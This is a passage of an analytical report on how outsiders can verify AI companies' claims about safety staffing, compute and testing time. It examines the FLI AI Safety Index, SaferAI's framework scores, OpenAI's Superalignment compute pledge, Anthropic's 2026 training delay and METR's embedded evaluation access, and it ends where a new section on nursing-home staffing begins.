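The lack of evidence of a safety team at xAI is a good reason to doubt that it has a large one, but it hardly helps outsiders tell a tiny team from none. Suppose, with invented numbers, that outsiders would notice a team of 50 people 95 per cent of the time, through its papers, its members' online profiles or its work in system cards, but a team of four only 30 per cent of the time. They would then be 14 times as likely to find nothing if xAI had four people as if it had 50 (70 per cent against 5 per cent), but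 only about 1.4 times as likely if it had nobody as if it had four (100 per cent against 70 per cent).

Somebody at xAI works on safety, since the company has published a framework with numerical thresholds and reports some tests for dangerous abilities, though one reviewer found "gaping holes" in the tests. The institute's claim is therefore believable only if "meaningful" refers to the team's size or influence, and the institute doesn't define the word. xAI reported four FTEs in Summer 2025, which supports that reading, but the figure was about a year old and xAI could have hired many people since.

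A missing answer can mean different things at different companies. Google DeepMind also gave no information about its safety teams, but nobody concludes that it has none, because its researchers publish a great deal, including a long technical report on how to make highly capable AI safe. xAI has no comparable body of work that would suggest it has safety teams.

But the institute was not entirely consistent. It told only one company to build a safety team, the one that had once disclosed its headcount. Its main recommendations to DeepSeek and Mistral don't mention safety teams, though neither company has ever returned the survey or published a safety framework. Other companies may conclude that it is safer never to answer.

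xAI could disprove the claim in a sentence by giving a current headcount. Its failure to do so is weak evidence that the number is still small, but only weak, since Anthropic and OpenAI don't give theirs either.

### What the institute can't check

The Future of Life Institute says that it "cannot independently verify" companies' claims and must assume that official reports are truthful. It has no access to staff lists or payrolls and doesn't ask companies for documents to support their headcounts, so the grading process wouldn't reveal it if Z.ai's "10+" were really six.

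Publishing the answers provides a partial check, because employees can see whether their company's answer is wrong, and anyone can search LinkedIn for the members of a team as small as xAI's. A false answer about work on catastrophic risks could also violate California's SB 53. But the law is a weak check on the only figure in the Summer 2026 edition, which came from Z.ai. The company is based in Beijing, where California's Attorney General would struggle to investigate, and its figure is for product safety, much of which may fall outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

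Companies decide what to disclose, so reviewers find it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. A company with 100 safety researchers and a secretive legal department can look the same as one with five researchers. The institute tries to choose indicators with good enough evidence to show real differences, so it leaves out some important uses of safety resources, such as spending on cybersecurity to stop thieves from copying a model.

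The institute also admits that its focus on documents may undervalue safety culture, and that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgements. Because the weights are flexible and individual grades are confidential, a reader can't tell whether any reviewers considered Z.ai's headcount, or how much weight they gave it.

Comparing companies across countries is also difficult. In 2025 the institute described its method as "rather Western-centric", because it rewards voluntary disclosure, which is less common among Chinese companies. It has since given reviewers a guide to Chinese rules and standards. One voluntary Chinese standard covers whether a company's leaders allocate sufficient resources to managing AI risks. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have also signed an industry pledge to establish specialised safety teams. Like the Seoul commitments, the pledge sets no size for the teams, at least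 in the part the institute quotes. The supposed Western bias did not appear in the answers on headcounts, where the only company to give a number in either of the last two editions was Chinese.

### Replies and criticism

Some critics question whether the index is neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that its reviewers share significant concerns about advanced AI. The concern is fair for the existential safety grades, because a reviewer who thought the danger was remote might have graded much more generously. It matters less for the survey answers, because a headcount does not depend on the reader's view of AI risk.

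The Future of Life Institute partly answers this criticism in its published method. It says it chose reviewers for their expertise and checked that they had no conflicts of interest. It also publishes the evidence they saw, so readers who distrust the grades can judge the evidence themselves, and it invites corrections by email. But a panel with a wider range of views on AI risk would do more to persuade sceptics.

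Mistral objected to the index's method, telling Axios that it penalises companies that release open models, which customers can download, modify and fit with their own safety controls. The complaint is partly fair, because one indicator assesses whether a company stops users from removing safeguards by training a model further, and that is very hard to do once anyone can download the model. But Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also release open models, and both scored more than twice as high as Mistral. Releasing open models also doesn't explain why Mistral has no published safety framework, and it wouldn't prevent the company from counting its safety staff. Outsiders can test an open model, but they can't learn from it how many people tested it before release.

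Other replies were less specific. xAI responded to the Winter 2025 edition with "Legacy media lies", according to The American Bazaar.

The institute points to participation as a sign of progress. *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the institute's announcement of the Winter 2025 edition, called the five companies' survey responses "a win for transparency". Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios in July 2026 that the survey was already influencing discussions inside companies, and that taking part "shows that they care". He may be right about the discussions, but outsiders can't observe them. The surveys have produced details on whistleblowing policies and outside testing that were hard to find elsewhere. They have revealed less about safety headcounts, which only one company has given in each edition, even though the number returning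 the survey rose from three in Summer 2025 to five in each edition since.

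## SaferAI's ratings: scoring what companies write about resources

The Future of Life Institute asks companies for headcounts and rarely gets them. SaferAI, a non-profit based in France, reads each company's safety framework and scores the text instead of sending out a survey, so a company that refuses to answer questions can still be rated. SaferAI rates only the twelve companies that had published a framework in line with the Seoul commitments, which means a company can avoid a rating by not publishing one.

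### How SaferAI scores a framework

SaferAI adapted its criteria from risk management in older industries, such as aviation and nuclear power. There are 65 of them, in four dimensions that each make up a quarter of the total:

- risk identification, or which dangers a company considers and how it looks for new ones;
- risk analysis and evaluation, or how much risk it will accept and how it measures that;
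- risk treatment, or what safeguards it uses and how it monitors them;
- risk governance, or who decides, who advises and who checks.

A company gets 0 per cent on a criterion if its framework doesn't mention the subject, 50 per cent for a decent description with important gaps, and 100 per cent for an exemplary one. A commitment worded as "we will" earns more than one worded as "we may consider". SaferAI then averages the scores, weighted by how important it thinks each criterion is.

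One researcher drafted the governance scores, another drafted the rest, and two more checked all the scores for consistency. SaferAI published its reasons for every score, usually with the passages it relied on. Readers can see why a company scored badly, which they can't do with the AI Safety Index reviewers' grades because those are confidential.

Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (July 2025) reported the first results of this method. SaferAI's later, fuller account changed some totals by a point or two. Its totals run from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing text on every criterion would score only 51 per cent.

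SaferAI scored frameworks from 2025, and some companies have rewritten theirs since. It read version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, Anthropic released a substantially different version in February 2026, arguing that the level of risk depends on what all developers do, not just on its own restraint. Anthropic had reached version 3.3 by late May 2026. Meta promises sufficient staff, money and compute in a framework it revised in April 2026, but SaferAI scored an earlier version.

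### Why SaferAI stopped reading other documents

SaferAI used a wider range of evidence in its first round, in October 2024. It read everything a company had made public, including system cards and research papers, and gave grades out of 5. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, SaferAI's post about that system, reported that every company was far below 4, the grade for strong risk management.

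Since then, SaferAI has read only frameworks, and it gives three reasons. A framework commits a company to future conduct, whereas a paper or system card may describe something the company did once. Some companies publish far more than others, so scoring everything they publish could favour the large ones. System cards are also difficult to score consistently because they vary so much in detail, even within one company.

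These are good reasons if the aim is to compare commitments, but the change excluded the documents most likely to contain resource figures. A system card can include how long testing took and how many people did it, while a framework can't, because the company writes it before testing the model. Under the current method, SaferAI could give Meta credit for promising to report the time and resources it spends on evaluations, but not for any figures in those reports.

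The change can also hide work that a company has paid for. In 2022, Anthropic published a paper on open-ended red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find dangers that nobody has listed in advance. Anthropic's framework didn't commit the company to repeating the exercise, so SaferAI gave it 0 per cent on that subject. SaferAI acknowledges the problem but says the paper might describe an experiment Anthropic has since dropped.

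Anthropic and Google DeepMind both scored lower in July 2025 than in the first round, and OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, said Google DeepMind did some good safety research but made few solid commitments in its policies. The method changed between the rounds, so the lower scores are not evidence that either company cut its safety work.

### The four criteria that mention resources

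Four of the 65 criteria are partly about the resources a company gives to safety. The table shows how much each counts towards the total.

| Criterion | What SaferAI looks for on resources | Share of total | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2.1 Internal red team | Its resources, time and access, and why they are adequate | 3.5% | 10% (Amazon, G42, Nvidia) |
| 1.2.2 Outside red team | The same | 1.5% | 10% (Amazon) |
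| 3.2.1.1 Drawing out a model's full abilities | Details such as the compute used | 1.5% | 90% (OpenAI) |
| 4.2.1 Executive risk officer "with sufficient resources" | Relevant staff for the officer | 0.8% | 75% (Anthropic) |

The two red-team criteria come closest to requiring figures. To score well, a company must commit to looking for unknown risks before release, describe the team's expertise, and give details of the team's resources, time and access to the model. A framework that promised "six people for four weeks, with the version without safeguards" would give readers a specific commitment to check.

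No company has written anything like that, and the points companies have earned here were not for disclosing resources. Nine of the twelve score 0 per cent on the internal team, and eleven score 0 per cent on the outside one. Amazon got 10 per cent on both because it describes a "strong network" of red teamers with deep expertise, who bring early insights into new abilities. SaferAI advised Amazon to commit to a process and to describe the team's methods and expertise, but didn't ask how many people are in the network or how much time they get.

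The third criterion covers elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full abilities. A company must explain why its elicitation would match that of a determined attacker, with details such as the compute it uses for fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). OpenAI scored 90 per cent for describing several methods with expertise. Anthropic and Microsoft each scored 75 per cent, although SaferAI noted that neither gave quantities.

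In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the 1 per cent compute figure, which an auditor could check. Restoring it could earn the company at most 25 points on a criterion worth 1.5 per cent of the total, or only about 0.4 points overall.

### An officer with "sufficient resources"

SaferAI's definition of criterion 4.2.1, which has the most promising name, requires an executive who makes sure the risk management process works but doesn't own the risks, so that the person can judge them independently. The executive must also have "the relevant staffing to execute on their responsibilities".

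Anthropic scored 75 per cent for its Responsible Scaling Officer. SaferAI quoted the officer's duties, which include approving training and deployment decisions and overseeing "the allocation of sufficient resources". It withheld full marks because it couldn't tell whether the officer takes the risk decisions or provides an independent check on them. SaferAI didn't comment on the officer's staff, and the quoted passage doesn't mention any, so the officer could oversee the allocation of resources to other people without having a team.

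The lower scores don't depend on staff either. G42 got 25 per cent for having a Chief Responsible AI Officer, and Cohere got the same because its chief executive delegates authority over risk to its Chief Scientist. Most of the others got nothing. In practice, SaferAI has scored whether the officer exists and how independent the role is, and has hardly applied the words "with sufficient resources".

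The criterion hardly affects the total anyway. Governance makes up 25 per cent of the total, the group of criteria on advice and challenge makes up 20 per cent of governance, and the officer is one of six equally weighted criteria in that group:

25% × 20% × 16.7% ≈ 0.8%

Anthropic's 75 per cent therefore adds about 0.6 points to its total of 34. Without the officer, it would have scored between 33 and 34 per cent and still come first, just ahead of OpenAI.

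### What the total reveals about resourcing

Together, the four criteria are worth 7.3 per cent of the total. The next table, calculated from SaferAI's detailed scores, shows how many points each company earned from them.

| Company | Total | Points from the four criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 1.8 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 1.4 |
| G42 | 24% | 1.3 |
| Meta | 21% | 0.8 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 0.8 |
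| Microsoft | 18% | 1.3 |
| Amazon | 18% | 0.9 |
| xAI | 16% | 0 |
| Nvidia | 16% | 0.4 |
| Magic | 11% | 0 |
| Naver | 10% | 0 |
| Cohere | 8% | 0.2 |

Every company got fewer than two points from criteria that mention resources, and those points were mostly for something else. The total score is therefore almost useless for judging how many people, chips or dollars a company gives to safety. For example, G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, outscored Google DeepMind by four points, but that doesn't mean G42 has the larger safety team.

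SaferAI's scores for how often companies test their models show that a better-written commitment can outscore one that may take more work. Naver scored 90 per cent for promising tests every three months, or whenever a model's performance increases sixfold. Anthropic scored 100 per cent with a six-month interval, because it was the only company to link its tests to both time and the compute used in training. Anthropic's longer interval might need half as many testers.

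A company could also improve its score without hiring anyone. Suppose Google DeepMind added a page about its internal and outside red teams, explaining who is on them, how long they get and why that is enough. If the page scored 90 per cent on both criteria, the company's total would rise by 4.5 points, putting it level with G42 or slightly ahead. Readers would gain figures that no framework has now. But SaferAI would be rewarding the description of the teams, not their size, so a small team with a persuasive justification could score as well as a large one.

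SaferAI set out to measure the quality of companies' commitments, and none of this is a flaw in that aim. But it could do more on resources without changing its approach. SaferAI notes that its criteria resemble parts of the EU Code of Practice and suggests aligning them more closely in future. A criterion based on the Code's four kinds of resource would reward disclosure if it gave high marks only to companies that state amounts.

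### Companies may do more or less than they write

SaferAI recognises that, as measures of practice, its scores could be too low for a company with strong internal practices and a short framework, and too high for one that makes detailed promises and ignores them. Its example of a broken promise is xAI, which released Grok 4 without a system card in July 2025 although it had committed in its framework to sharing test results. SaferAI also warns that public ratings may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputations, and that outsiders can't distinguish these cases without independent audits.

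Its second limitation is that it scores whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good. A company could promise an outside audit and then choose an auditor who lacked expertise or independence. This would matter a great deal for resources, because almost any amount can be called "sufficient".

SaferAI scores the text anyway because it thinks companies should put these practices in writing. Staff, regulators and the public can hold a company to a written commitment made before a danger appears. Companies may worry that detailed promises expose them to legal claims, but SaferAI says frameworks are supposed to create that kind of accountability. In its view, a low score means that the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management.

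The argument has become stronger since California began to penalise large developers that don't follow their own frameworks. It works best for specific promises, such as a test every six months, and is much weaker for a promise of "sufficient resources". The Future of Life Institute reported that reviewers of the Winter 2025 AI Safety Index saw a persistent gap between published frameworks and practice. If they are right, outsiders should not assume that a company with a well-written clause on resources provides the money.

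### G42's framework and the mismatched tables

SaferAI discloses that it helped to write G42's framework, which it also rated. G42 came third, behind Anthropic and OpenAI. It did especially well on governance, scoring 90 per cent each for its management risk committee and its commitment to yearly outside audits.

SaferAI may still have scored its client's work fairly. People who know the criteria will naturally help a company write a framework that satisfies them, and SaferAI published its reasons, so readers can check each score. On the four criteria that mention resources, G42 did no better than several other companies. But SaferAI was judging text it had contributed to, and having an outsider score G42 would have been a simple precaution.

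SaferAI's published scores also contain inconsistencies. The governance scores of five companies differ between its summary and its detailed table.

| Company | Governance score in the summary | Governance score in the detailed table |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 35% | 39% |
| G42 | 38% | 42% |
| Microsoft | 24% | 27% |
| xAI | 16% | 19% |
| Google DeepMind | 11% | 12% |

SaferAI gives xAI 25 per cent for naming the person responsible for each risk in its discussion but 75 per cent in its detailed table, which accounts for the whole three-point difference. SaferAI probably revised some scores and didn't update every table. Microsoft's scores on the risk officer criterion also differ, with 25 per cent in the table and apparently 0 per cent in the discussion, so its points from the four resource criteria may be 1.1 instead of 1.3.

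Governance is a quarter of the total, so none of these differences changes a company's overall score by more than about a point. They still matter when comparing companies only a point apart.

### Whether other ratings agree

SaferAI rates Meta just above Google DeepMind, at 21 per cent against 20, but the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index puts Google DeepMind well ahead, with 2.08 to Meta's 1.10 in the Winter 2025 edition. Meta narrowed the gap in the Summer 2026 edition but still received a lower grade. AI Lab Watch also rates Google DeepMind higher, at 20 per cent against Meta's 5.

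SaferAI explains that the other ratings use broader evidence, such as safety research and system cards. Meta's framework describes in more detail how its models might cause harm and how it will monitor them after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases like "if deemed necessary". SaferAI's ratings and the others can both be right, since one company may make firmer promises while the other does more research.

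Meta's lead over Google DeepMind is also small enough to depend on a single judgement. One criterion, whether a company publishes step-by-step accounts of how harm could occur, is worth 4 per cent of the total. SaferAI gave Meta 50 per cent on it and Google DeepMind 25 per cent. If it had given Meta 25 per cent too, the two companies would have tied.

The broader ratings are slightly more informative about resources, because safety research takes more staff and compute than writing a framework.

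Agreement between SaferAI's ratings and the AI Safety Index is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's criteria in its July 2025 index. Two of the institute's scoring sheets, *Risk Identification* (2025) and *Risk Governance* (2025), show this. The institute's newsletter described SaferAI's results from the same month as similar to its own, with Anthropic first and OpenAI second. The governance sheet includes SaferAI's criterion on an executive risk officer "with sufficient resources" and gives the same scores as SaferAI's detailed table for the five companies it covers: 75 per cent for Anthropic and 0 for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Because both sets of scores rest on this one criterion, they are not separate assessments of Anthropic's resources, and neither is based on a figure.

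The sheet on risk identification has one line for the expertise of the internal red team and another for its methodology, including resources, time and access to the model. All five companies scored 0 per cent on methodology. Separate lines are clearer than the combined criterion SaferAI later used, under which Amazon earned points for its experts without describing their time or budget.

The borrowed criteria can't explain the disagreement over Meta and Google DeepMind. Meta scored 33 per cent on the risk identification sheet, against 17 for Google DeepMind, and the two were almost level on the governance sheet. Google DeepMind's higher overall grade must therefore come from other parts of the index, which also covers subjects such as current harms and information sharing.

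## Company claims about computing power and testing time

SaferAI scores the promises in companies' frameworks. Companies also make claims about safety resources in blog posts, essays and interviews, and a few of those claims contain a number or a date. Someone can test a claim only if they have the company's records and the claim is clear enough to compare with them.

### OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge

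On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a research team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The team's job was to find, within four years, a way to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI said it was dedicating to this problem "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

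OpenAI's pledge gives a percentage, the date that fixes the total compute it applies to, and a period that ends in July 2027. None of the resource clauses in the leading companies' safety frameworks is as specific. But OpenAI didn't say how much compute it had secured, so outsiders couldn't convert the percentage into a number of chips.

Some readers overestimated the pledge. The South China Morning Post described it as 20 per cent of the computing power OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which sounds like a share of all the computing power the company would have. US senators made a similar assumption in 2024 when they asked whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to give safety research 20 per cent of its computing resources.

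A hypothetical example shows how much it matters how the pledge is read. Suppose OpenAI had 100,000 chips in the first year of the pledge and the number doubled every year. Over four years it would have 1.5 million chip-years of compute, where a chip-year is one chip running for a year.

| Reading of the pledge | Compute owed | Share of all compute over four years | Share of the first year's compute, at a steady pace |
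|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of everything OpenAI has in those years | 300,000 chip-years | 20% | 20% |
| A fifth of the July 2023 chips, for all four years | 80,000 chip-years | 5% | 20% |
| A fifth of one year's use of those chips, spread over four years | 20,000 chip-years | 1% | 5% |

The words "secured to date" rule out the top row. The bottom row is possible if OpenAI was counting a fixed amount of computing time it had already bought. A company that grew this fast could therefore keep its 20 per cent promise while giving the work about 1 per cent of its compute.

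The pledge was also unclear about who would get the compute. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute, so it could have counted their compute too. It could also have met part of the pledge with existing chips, if researchers who joined the team brought theirs with them. Leike said that most of OpenAI's earlier alignment team had joined Superalignment, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023).

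Nor did OpenAI promise a steady pace. It could give the work very little compute for three years and the rest in the fourth.

### What the team received

The Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Goldman (2024) cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold its work into wider research. Leike said on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and also complained about a compute shortage. Fortune (2024) later listed eight more researchers who had left by August, including OpenAI co-founder John Schulman.

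A few days after the resignations, Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had never allocated the promised compute to the team. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and that the team's compute had never come close to 20 per cent. Quartz, which summarised the report, asked OpenAI for comment and got no immediate response.

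The sources were anonymous and may have exaggerated, having just lost an argument over resources. But there were several, Leike had publicly made the same complaint, and OpenAI could have answered with a figure. It's not surprising that nobody gave their name, since California's whistleblower protections would not take effect for more than a year and a half.

In its reply to the senators, OpenAI said it had committed at least 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by July 2023 to "AI safety" over "a multi-year period". This gave the pledge's total accurately but changed its purpose. The original pledge was for controlling superintelligent systems, and OpenAI had described that work as additional to its efforts to make current products such as ChatGPT safer. "AI safety" could include both, which would make the pledge much easier to keep. The reply didn't include how much compute OpenAI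 had provided so far.

daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent* summarises a later, 18-month New Yorker investigation, which estimated that the team received only 1 to 2 per cent of compute. That is lower than any of the steady-pace shares in the example. If the estimate is right, OpenAI was either well behind a steady pace or planning to provide most of the compute later, through other teams.

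The evidence strongly suggests that the Superalignment team didn't get what most people thought OpenAI had promised it. But the pledge as written gives OpenAI until July 2027 to provide the compute, so OpenAI may not have broken it. Even then, outsiders could only judge whether OpenAI had kept the pledge if it published its 2023 compute total, the amount it had used since, and a list of the projects it counted.

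### Months or days of testing

Claims about testing time seem easier to check, because days are a standard unit. *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (Financial Times, April 2025) reported that OpenAI was giving its testers far less time than before. *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Semafor, 2025) reported that the company had cut testing time from months to days. *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* (City AM) added that some testers had less than a week with a new model, whereas GPT-4 had six months of testing in 2023. One person then testing a model called the change "reckless".

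When another journalist asked about the report, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated Preparedness Framework, which doesn't specify how much time testers should have.

To check the report, an outsider would need to know when each team first got a near-final version of the model, when the team finished testing, and when OpenAI released the model. Only the release date is normally public. The version matters because a team might spend two months testing early versions and then have four days with the one customers will use. OpenAI could honestly call this two months of testing, even if the testers say they had four days.

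An average would also hide differences between teams. If five teams test a model for 60, 40, 20, 6 and 4 days, it is true both that testing took up to 60 days and that some testers had only four. The company can cite the first figure and a critic the second.

GPT-4's six-month testing period may not be a fair baseline either. It could include time spent fixing problems as well as finding them, and OpenAI had less competition then. If automation explains the shorter period, OpenAI would need to show which tests it had automated and how long the others took.

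Periods that companies, journalists and evaluators have made public are hard to compare, because they cover different kinds of work.

| Company | Work | Reported time | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety testing of GPT-4, 2023 | Six months | City AM |
| OpenAI | Safety testing of new models, 2025 | Days, sometimes less than a week | Financial Times, citing testers |
| Two companies in the AI Safety Index, Summer 2026 | Longest access for any outside evaluator before release | More than two weeks | The companies |
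| Anthropic | Outside study of how much AI speeds up its research, 2026 | Eleven weeks | METR |

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, or roughly 28 weeks of one person's work. This is the only entry with both dates and staffing. The study was not a test of a model before release, so its eleven weeks don't show that Anthropic gives testers more time than OpenAI does.

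A headcount alone would have been misleading. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) counted six METR employees at Anthropic's offices in October. Six people for eleven weeks would suggest 66 person-weeks of work, more than twice the effort METR reported for the study, though the six may have had other tasks. If system cards gave the dates, model version and full-time equivalents for each outside evaluator, readers could compare the access different companies allow. The EU Code's example of 20 business days would also be easier to apply.

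### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed its next large training run. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed laws to slow the development of the most powerful AI, and presented Anthropic's measures as first steps towards following those proposals voluntarily.

*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company was also moving more than 100 technical staff from teams that make its models more powerful to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Dozens of their colleagues had already moved in recent months. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei said these would make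 up some of the lost time, "but far from all" of it.

*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei said the aim was to hold Anthropic to a higher standard. The company had gone public eleven days earlier, after raising a record $81 billion, so a false announcement could cause trouble with investors as well as bad publicity.

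Outsiders can confirm very little of this themselves.

| Claim | What outsiders can see | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic postponed pretraining from November to January | Nothing directly | The original schedule and records of what its chips did |
| More than 100 technical staff are moving to safety work | Perhaps some new job titles on LinkedIn | Lists of staff and their projects before and after |
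| Anthropic has paused general release of new frontier models | Whether it releases one | Public announcements |
| Anthropic will wait 14 days before using new models for capabilities research | Nothing directly | The date training ended and a log of how staff used the model |

Anthropic hadn't published a plan against which outsiders could measure the delay. A company waiting for chips or a better design could announce the same dates and call them a safety measure. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this, and it would be odd to invent staff transfers that a few thousand colleagues could check. But to rule it out, an outsider would need a schedule written before the decision.

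The financial cost of the delay is just as hard to see. Anthropic says that demand for its compute has historically exceeded supply, so it could use the chips set aside for training to serve paying customers during the delay. It would still lose time against its rivals, but it might lose less money than if the chips sat idle for six weeks.

Anthropic's pause on releases is the easiest claim to check, because anyone can see whether the company releases a model. It stopped general release of new frontier models until it could improve its classifiers, the programs that detect attempts at misuse (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The lack of a new model won't mean much for a while, though, because Anthropic released models in September, October and on 9 November, and a gap of three or four weeks was normal for it in 2026. A gap of several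 months would be noticeable.

The staff transfers may matter more than the delay, but that depends on how long they last and what the people do. If 100 people move to safety for six weeks, they add about eleven and a half person-years of work. If they stay for a year, they add 100. An engineer who used to make models run faster for customers might now make the monitoring system run faster, which would help safety, or might continue the same work with it now labeled as safety. Anthropic didn't publish the number of people already working on safety, so readers can't tell whether 100 more would double the total or add a tenth.

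In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, wrote that the group's model estimated the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thought this was slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. The estimate leaves out whatever the transferred staff achieve in those weeks, though their work was Anthropic's stated reason for the delay.

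### The 14-day wait

When a model advances the frontier, Anthropic promises not to use it for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" during "the first 14 days after training". The waiting period is meant to slow the cycle in which AI models help to build their successors. Häggström (2026), who quotes the promise in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds it hopelessly inadequate.

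Amodei suggested that the law should require 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic's own wait is less than a quarter of the minimum he proposed. There is a reasonable case for starting small, because a company that waits alone gives its competitors an advantage, and a short trial might reveal practical problems before a legislature sets the rules. Lifland welcomed the practice and expected the wait to matter more than the six-week delay. The group's median estimate is that full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later if Anthropic kept to the wait throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress.

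Like the 20 per cent pledge, the promise contains an exact number surrounded by words that Anthropic would have to define.

- Training has several stages, and staff can use early versions of a model before the last stage ends. If Anthropic starts the clock at the end of pretraining, the 14 days might pass before the model is fully trained.
- Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier, so a modest upgrade might be exempt.
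- Some research serves two purposes. A better way of checking a model's reasoning could make it both safer and more capable, and Anthropic could call that safety research.
- Anthropic describes the wait as an experiment, so it could end the practice without breaking a promise.

Anthropic could remove most of this doubt by publishing its definitions and, for each model, the dates when training ended and when the model was first used in capabilities research. These dates would reveal little about how the model works, though they would still be self-reported.

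Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, had asked for something similar in September. He told Fortune (2026), in response to earlier temporary slowdowns, that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

### Claims that METR could check

METR may be able to check claims that the public can't. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. The company said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some information would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Outsiders would need that compute and training information to check a compute pledge or a training delay.

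For its study of Anthropic's research speed, METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on training compute and headcount. METR wanted to know how fast Anthropic's models were improving, but similar records could also show how much the company spent on safety. However, Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR could not freely explore Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

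Anthropic could also limit what METR published. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could share its main conclusions and disclose which of them depended on redacted evidence, but readers had to trust its judgement of that evidence.

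Anthropic's August 2026 report shows what such access can reveal. The company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". METR also saw the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought it was more likely too high than too low. The company still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

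This mattered because Anthropic had set itself a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. The public statement matched Anthropic's best guess but left out how uncertain that guess was and how close it was to the threshold. A company could report safety spending in the same way, announcing that "more than 5 per cent" of its research compute goes to safety when its private estimate is anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent, depending on which projects count.

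Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that embedded evaluators can do the work of bank inspectors, a comparison Amodei had made. Inspectors are effective because a government can punish the bank. METR is better suited to checking figures than to enforcing promises, because it can publish its disagreement, as it did over the warning threshold, but can't fine Anthropic or make it hire more safety staff.

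### Shares, grants and foundation money

Companies also describe their safety effort in ways that can't be compared with a budget. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing the risks of AI, informing the public about them, and advocating regulation. He didn't say how those efforts were measured, and they include lobbying and public communication as well as research. The statement therefore can't be checked against Anthropic's estimate that safety took about 6 per cent of its research compute in one week of 2026.

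Announcements about money often concern grants to outsiders, which are separate from what a company spends on making its own models safe.

| Source of the claim | Share or amount | What it covers | Spent inside the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 20% | Compute secured by July 2023 | Yes |
| Anthropic, 2026 | About 6% | Research compute in one week | Yes |
| Amodei, 2026 | "A substantial fraction" | Anthropic's efforts on AI risks | Mostly |
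| OpenAI, 2026 | $7.5 million | A fund for alignment research | No |
| OpenAI, 2026 | $2 million | Grants for research on AI and mental health | No |
| OpenAI Foundation, 2026 | At least $1 billion in a year | Several causes, including resilience to AI | No |

The foundation is a separate organisation from OpenAI, and none of its grants has to fund testers there. Its $1 billion equals 2 per cent of the $50 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026, but that percentage is not a measure of OpenAI's own spending on safety.

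Grants are easier to check in one respect, because the recipient also keeps accounts and an outsider can ask whether the money arrived and what it paid for. When a company spends money on its own safety teams, it usually holds all the records.

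## Nursing homes and research spending: what checks on self-reported figures found

Outsiders have hardly begun to check AI companies' figures on safety resources, but researchers have tested self-reported figures in two other fields where organizations benefit from reporting higher numbers. American nursing homes get a better public rating for having more staff, and some Chinese companies pay less tax if they spend enough on research.

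### Two weeks of self-reported staffing

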